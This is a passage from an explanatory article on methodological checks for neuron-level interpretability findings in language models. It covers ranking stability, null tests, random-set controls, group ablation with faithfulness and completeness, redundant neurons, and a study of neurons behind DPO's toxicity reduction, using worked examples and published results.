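All of these overlaps are far above chance. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 350,208 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 50 would share 0.007 neurons on average. The list was very stable when only the sample of prompts changed, but much less stable with a different kind of input change or a different output measure, so a bootstrap alone would have overstated its reliability.

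The counts of 31 to 36 shared neurons, which Liu and colleagues describe as a consensus, each compare only two of the three lists. The number on all three could be anywhere from 18 to 31. The score also builds in some agreement because its factor for output weights doesn't change with the prompt, so a neuron with a large factor has an advantage on all three lists. A ranking by measured patching effects has no such fixed factor and might overlap less.

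The top-ranked neuron can change even when two lists overlap well. The neuron that ranked first for harmful prompts in general fell below 500th place for prompts about suicide, although the two lists had 33 neurons in common.

A neuron's place may also depend on the state of the other neurons. Liu and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons singly and in pairs. With ΔF for the change in the output measure, they computed

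violation = |ΔF of both − ΔF of the first − ΔF of the second| / |ΔF of both|

An additivity violation of 0 means that two neurons' effects add up. Among the top 15 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the mean violation was 0.022 for pairs with measurable effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.064 for pairs in the same layer but 0.259 for pairs in different layers, where ablating the earlier neuron can change the later one's input. In two other models, the test was inconclusive because single-neuron effects were too small to distinguish from noise. Rankings of single neurons therefore seem most reliable within one layer and for neurons with clear effects.

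### One neuron across repeated samples

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of a different attribution score in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. They describe how an MLP block behaves near a given input with a vector called the centroid. Each entry is the sensitivity of the sum of the block's outputs to one input coordinate. A neuron's score is the relative change in the centroid when they alter the neuron, averaged over 256 random points close to the input.

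Walker and colleagues applied the new score to one MLP block of GPT-2 Large, using a prompt about picking a pear and then an apple. Earlier work had identified neuron 892 in that block as responsible for predicting "an". The new score ranked it roughly tenth among the block's 5,120 neurons, at about the 99.8th percentile. They then redrew the 256 points several times and varied how far the points could lie from the original input. They report that the neurons' scores varied little between draws and that neuron 892's percentile was stable across distances.

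The test shows that 256 points are enough to estimate the score and that the distance setting hardly matters for this neuron. But all the points surround the input from a single prompt, so the test does not show whether the ranking would hold for a sentence about an orange or an umbrella. A stable percentile for one neuron, chosen because it was already known to matter, also does not show how much the other neurons' ranks changed.

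### Null tests

Some neuron always ranks first, even if no neuron matters. Null tests repeat the same procedure in a setting where the effect of interest should be absent, to see what results the analysis still produces.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied what they call Rosetta Neurons, which behave alike in separately trained models. They ran two models on the same inputs and matched two neurons if each had the activations most correlated with the other's. The number of matches grew roughly as the neuron count to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. But larger models also have more neurons to match, so the researchers needed to test whether the growth came from the matching procedure.

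They repeated the analysis on untrained networks with random weights, using three random seeds, and found few matches and no consistent growth with size. In a second null test, they kept the trained networks but misaligned the inputs, so the procedure no longer compared responses to the same material. The growth disappeared there too. The two tests rule out different explanations, because random weights remove everything the models have learned, while misaligned inputs leave the trained neurons intact.

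Dravid and colleagues also varied k, the number of closest counterparts that can count as a match, from its default of 1. In a top-k list ranked by effect, k is instead the length of the list, and researchers can vary it for the same reason, to check that a conclusion about the top 50 also holds for the top 40 or 60.

Attribution scores allow similar checks. Adebayo and colleagues used random weights to expose faulty saliency maps, and Walker and colleagues report that their own maps carry no information when the network is untrained. For patching effects, a researcher can also keep the trained model and toss a coin for each prompt pair to decide whether to reverse the signs of all the neurons' effects. The researcher then recomputes every neuron's mean, records the largest absolute value, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the absolute value of a neuron's real mean exceeds 95% of those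 maxima, the neuron stands out even after allowing for the search across all neurons.

Neuron A shows why the choice of quantity matters here too. Its four effects of 10 all get the same sign in one of every eight repeats, reproducing its absolute mean of 0.40. The 95% threshold is therefore at least 0.40, and none of the eight neurons exceeds it. Dividing each mean by its standard error before taking the maximum prevents A from setting the threshold. In a sweep of 36,864 neurons, the threshold would be roughly 5 standard errors if the neurons' errors were independent. G, at 7 standard errors, and B, at 6, would pass, while E, F and A would not.

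Méloux and colleagues cite hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues of whether a given circuit is faithful to the model. These tests treat the circuit as fixed, so a circuit could pass even if another sample of prompts would have produced a different one.

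## Interventions on the top-ranked neurons as a group

A list of neurons can be reproducible and still fail to explain the model's behaviour. Each neuron is chosen by the effect of patching it separately, or an estimate of that effect, so the list does not show what the neurons do together. Testing their combined effect takes four steps.

1. Rank the neurons on one set of prompts and fix the top k.
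2. Take held-out prompts, which played no part in the ranking.
3. Ablate or patch all k neurons at once and measure the change in the output.
4. Do the same with many random sets of k neurons from the same layers.

The researcher can also turn the test around and ablate every neuron except the k. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses both versions with mean ablation. With m for the average output measure, it defines

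faithfulness = (m with only the k neurons intact − m with all neurons ablated) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons ablated)

Completeness uses the same scale as faithfulness but measures the model with only the top k neurons ablated. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron ablated, 3.3 with only the top 50 intact and 1.9 with only the top 50 ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.8 and completeness 0.4. The top 50 neurons recover most of the logit difference on their own, but the others can partly replace them.

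*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found such replacements in a small model built for interpretability research. It selected up to 50 neurons for each of 16 prompts. Fifteen of the prompts reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12 neurons. With 20 neurons, completeness was 0.2 or lower for only 11 prompts. On some of the others, a small set reproduced the prediction, but ablating that set left much of the predicted word's probability intact. The paper selected and tested each set on the same prompt, so these figures do not measure how the sets perform on new prompts.

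### Two redundant neurons

Suppose neurons J and K each add 3 to the logit difference, but a later layer caps the total at 4.

| Neurons carrying clean information | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| J only | 3 |
| K only | 3 |
| Both | 4 |

Noising either J or K alone lowers the logit difference by 1, but noising both lowers it by 4, twice the sum of the separate effects. Denoising either neuron alone restores 3, but denoising both restores only 4, less than the sum of 6.

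A noising sweep would rank J and K below a neuron with an independent effect of 1.5. If both fall outside the top k, ablating the top k cannot reveal them. The researcher can reveal them by ablating all the other neurons instead, because the logit difference then falls by more than expected from the list.

### Freezing neurons in a comparison task

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a group test on held-out examples. The paper studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, names the larger of two numbers. The clean prompt might contain 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt 3 and 10. Patching the clean activations into the corrupted run makes the model answer 3, so the patch transfers the position of the larger number, not its value.

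They patched a two-dimensional part of the residual stream that encodes both numbers, just before the MLP block in layer 14. To find the neurons that pass this information on, they kept the patch in place and froze neurons at their values from the unpatched corrupted run. If freezing a neuron makes the patch fail, some of the patch's effect went through that neuron.

Hindupur and colleagues ranked the 37,888 neurons in the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15 by attribution patching on 128 fitting examples. They then froze the top k neurons on 400 separate evaluation examples, for eight values of k from 1 to 3,000, and compared the results with two random draws of k neurons. Another part of the study showed the need for separate examples, because a residual-stream direction fitted on only 16 examples worked on all of those but on only 69% of new ones.

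One ranking uses prompt pairs that differ in the first number, and another uses pairs that differ in the second. The two top-20 lists share 12 neurons, six in each layer, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. Two random lists would share about 0.01 neurons on average. Freezing the 12 shared neurons significantly reduced how often the patch changed the answer.

This supports the claim that the patch works partly through these neurons. It doesn't show that the model needs them on ordinary prompts, and Hindupur and colleagues say that much of their analysis establishes sufficiency, not necessity. The evaluation examples also use the same sentence template as the fitting examples, so they test new numbers but not new wording.

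### How much a random control can rule out

Two random draws are a weak control. If the selected neurons were no better than a random set, intervening on them would still do more damage than both draws one time in three. The chance of exceeding every draw falls to 1 in 20 with 19 draws and 1 in 101 with 100. Two draws also give almost no information about how much random sets vary.

If freezing 12 selected neurons stops the patch from working and freezing two random sets of 12 changes nothing, the difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But a random draw of 12 from 37,888 neurons has only about a 0.4% chance of including any of the 12 strongest. The control can therefore show that freezing 12 arbitrary neurons doesn't stop the patch from working, but not that the selected 12 have more effect than the next 12 on the list.

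Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) made a stricter comparison. It ablated the top 20 edges and compared the damage with that from ablating 100 sets of 20 edges sampled from ranks 21 to 200, and from ablating blocks of 20 neighbouring ranks. In GPT-2, ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness to 0.014, while the most damaging alternative left it at 0.712. A similar test for neurons would show whether the cut-off at k separates important neurons from less important ones or falls within a gradual decline in importance.

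### A group that passes every usual check

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba". Removing these neurons leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons leaves it at 0.91. Yavuz uses smaller models and groups of 12 neurons to ask how much of such a group is necessary.

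The 12 candidates are the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by gradient estimate. Including the second six tests whether neurons that are weak alone matter in combination. Yavuz measured all 2^12 = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, including the empty one. A search that drops one neuron at a time would stop after finding one small working set, whereas measuring every subset shows whether a different set would also work. The same analysis for 18 neurons would take 262,144 measurements.

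In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. The output measure was the margin, the logit difference between the right and wrong options. Zero-ablating the 12 top-ranked neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zero-ablating 12 random ones barely changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive, and no pair of neurons interacted beyond the threshold. On ten new questions, ablating the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

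Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model relies on for all these questions, not information about Paris or Stockholm. A random-neuron control cannot detect this problem, because random neurons do not carry that signal.

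### How thresholds decide which sets count

Yavuz calls a subset effective if its effect exceeds a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70% of the whole group's effect. An effective subset is minimal if no smaller set within it is also effective. Suppose four neurons, W, X, Y and Z, contribute 36%, 28%, 21% and 15% of a group's effect, and their effects add up.

| Threshold | Minimal sets | Do any two share no neuron? | Neuron in every set |
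|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | W; X+Y; X+Z; Y+Z | Yes | None |
| 50% | W+X; W+Y; W+Z; X+Y+Z | No | None |
| 70% | W+X+Y; W+X+Z; W+Y+Z | No | W |

The measurements are the same in each row, but W is replaceable at thresholds of 30% and 50% and indispensable at 70%. A claim that a neuron is necessary therefore needs to specify the threshold.

Yavuz found between 15 and 306 minimal sets per capital question at the 50% threshold. For eight of the ten questions, some pairs of these sets had no neuron in common. Such pairs would be impossible if all 12 effects were positive and exactly additive, because two sets with no shared neurons cannot each supply more than half of the total. Some candidates probably have negative effects, which would make the group's total smaller than the sum of the positive effects.

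A subset can also count as effective without changing any answer. Yavuz first required a subset to remove half of the original margin, but none of the 4,096 subsets did. The replacement threshold, half of the group's effect, is only about 13% of the margin.

### Twelve neurons and two-hop questions

The second experiment used multi-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to identify Simba, the bridge, before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each model could solve. The patch copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" An answer counts as flipped when the model scores the bridge above the correct answer.

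| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains flipped by patching all 12 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Subset's effect relative to the sum of single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
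| Effect on the group's own chain, as a share of the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on other chains, as a share of the margin | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Each chain had only one random draw, but none of the 32 draws flipped an answer, which is better evidence than a single draw for a single prompt.

Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. Whether separate subsets could each flip it seemed to depend on the model's confidence. They could in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. When the margin is small, a subset needs less of the group's effect to change the answer, so enough may remain for a second subset to change it too. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

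The effects were less additive than in the capital questions. Intervening on a subset had about 80% of the summed effects of intervening on each of its neurons alone. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction, but many interactions too small to detect can add up to a shortfall of this size. For example, if the single effects sum to 5 logits and the whole group's effect is 4, the shortfall averages only 0.015 logits across the 66 pairs.

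Yavuz also measured every subset on rephrased versions of the same question. The Spearman correlation with the original effects was 0.97 or 0.98 in all three models. This is strong agreement, but it is weaker evidence than the number of subsets suggests, because nearly additive effects depend on little more than 12 numbers. Larger subsets also tend to have larger effects whatever the question, so the correlation would still be about 0.75 if the 12 effects on each phrasing were unrelated numbers between 0 and some maximum.

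The groups had little effect on other chains, so they are more specific than the neurons in the capital questions. But patching in values from an unrelated two-hop question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so the groups don't carry only the bridge, and much of the effect comes from disrupting the correct answer.

### Curves over the number of neurons

A single value of k can mislead, so some researchers plot the group's effect against k. The curve rises while the added neurons still increase the effect, and levels off when they do nothing or duplicate neurons already in the set. A falling curve can occur without any interaction between neurons, though it is often read as evidence that they interfere with one another. The next table adds up the mean effects of the eight invented neurons in two orders, assuming that the effects are additive.

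| k | Neuron added by signed effect | Running total | Neuron added by absolute effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.40 | A | 0.40 |
| 2 | E | 0.48 | F | 0.31 |
| 3 | G | 0.55 | E | 0.39 |
| 4 | B | 0.61 | G | 0.46 |
| 5 | D | 0.63 | B | 0.52 |
| 6 | H | 0.63 | C | 0.47 |
| 7 | C | 0.58 | D | 0.49 |
| 8 | F | 0.49 | H | 0.49 |

The curve for the signed order rises, levels off and falls because neurons with negative effects come last. The curve for the absolute order zigzags to the same end point. A researcher can check for interactions by plotting the running total of the single-neuron effects beside the measured curve, since the gap between the two lines is the part that single effects do not explain.

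Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, plotted such curves for a network that turns electrical recordings from inside one person's brain into speech sounds. The person spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently or imagined saying them. Maghsoudi and Mishra patched neurons from a run on one of these speech modes into a run on another and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual sounds. They ranked neurons by the mean effect of patching each one alone, largest improvement first, and then patched the top k together.

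No single neuron changed the result much. As k increased, the curves generally rose and then fell. The gains were largest when activations from spoken sentences replaced those from mimed or imagined ones. Where patching the convolutional layer helped, the curve peaked at a larger k than in the recurrent layers. Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that the transfer depends on a restricted set of neurons and that adding more introduces interference.

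The early rise supports the first part of that conclusion, although the ranking used the whole dataset, so selection may have inflated the rise. The fall is weaker evidence for interference, because the paper ranks neurons by signed effect and does not plot the additive prediction. The paper also does not compare the neuron curves with random sets of equal size, although it does so for groups of convolutional channels.

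Each curve must end at the source run's score, because every later step in this network depends only on the patched layer, and replacing the whole layer therefore reproduces the source run's output. The average correlation is 0.75 for spoken sentences and 0.57 for mimed ones, so a curve from spoken to mimed should end well above its starting level, even if it dips on the way. The paper reports 0.95 for replacing the whole layer, which is higher than the spoken sentences' own score. The 0.75 and 0.95 may come from different sentences or scoring procedures, which makes it hard to compare the curves with full replacement.

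The top neurons also differed between sentences. Even in the most consistent case, patching recurrent neurons from spoken into mimed sentences, the best single neuron was one of the five most frequent top neurons for only 35% of 200 sentences. A ranking by mean effect can therefore produce a useful group even though few of its members are the best choice for any particular sentence.

### What 256 toxicity neurons missed

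A group test can also show that a plausible selection of neurons is far too small. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Lee and colleagues had proposed that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by weakening a few toxic neurons.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then selected the 256 MLP neurons whose output weights align most closely with it. They set these neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table gives toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, where lower is better.

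| Model | Original | 256 neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the measure. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier abstract on the same question, reported 31.8% from ablating the toxic neurons. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), an earlier version of the patching study, reported 4.9% from projections onto the toxic direction.

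Yang and colleagues divide all neurons that push less towards toxicity after DPO into four groups, based on whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before training. The original selection ranked neurons by signed alignment, so it left out every neuron that points away from toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, patching neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations lowered the score to 0.407. Also patching those that point away and had negative activations lowered it to 0.216.

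The selection also missed many small changes. The four groups contain between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons in each model. In GPT-2 Medium, that is 57,501 neurons, about 225 times as many as in the first selection. The 256 neurons in that selection had about 44 times as much effect per neuron, so the ranking did find unusually influential neurons. However, their prominence does not show that they explain most of the behaviour.

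This comparison uses sets of different sizes. It also has no held-out prompts, because Yang and colleagues selected the four groups using activations from the same collection of prompts on which they measured toxicity. They included only neurons that had changed in the helpful direction, which may be why patching the groups outperformed DPO itself in two models. As a check, they patched all the remaining neurons instead. Toxicity then rose in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium, so changing half of the neurons does not reduce toxicity by itself.

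### Other behaviours and other sets

A group test measures only the outputs the researcher chooses. In GPT-2 Medium, patching the four groups left perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, unchanged, but a score for word overlap with Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.193 to 0.170. A test that recorded only toxicity would have missed this drop. Neither perplexity nor word overlap covers abilities such as arithmetic or translation.

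Researchers can look for side effects by running the same ablation on unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how specific neuron circuits are to their own task, and reports an average specificity gap of 29.4 percentage points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation for circuits found with one gradient method. Zero ablation may make neurons look less specific because it also removes constant signals that many tasks share.

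No group test can show that a set is unique. Yavuz's exhaustive search covers only subsets of 12 preselected neurons, and GPT-2 small alone has about 10^46 possible sets of 12. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which Yavuz cites, found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each small and faithful. A researcher can search for an alternative set by ablating the selected neurons, ranking the remaining neurons again in the damaged model and testing the new list. If the behaviour survives the first ablation, the second ranking may show which neurons took over.
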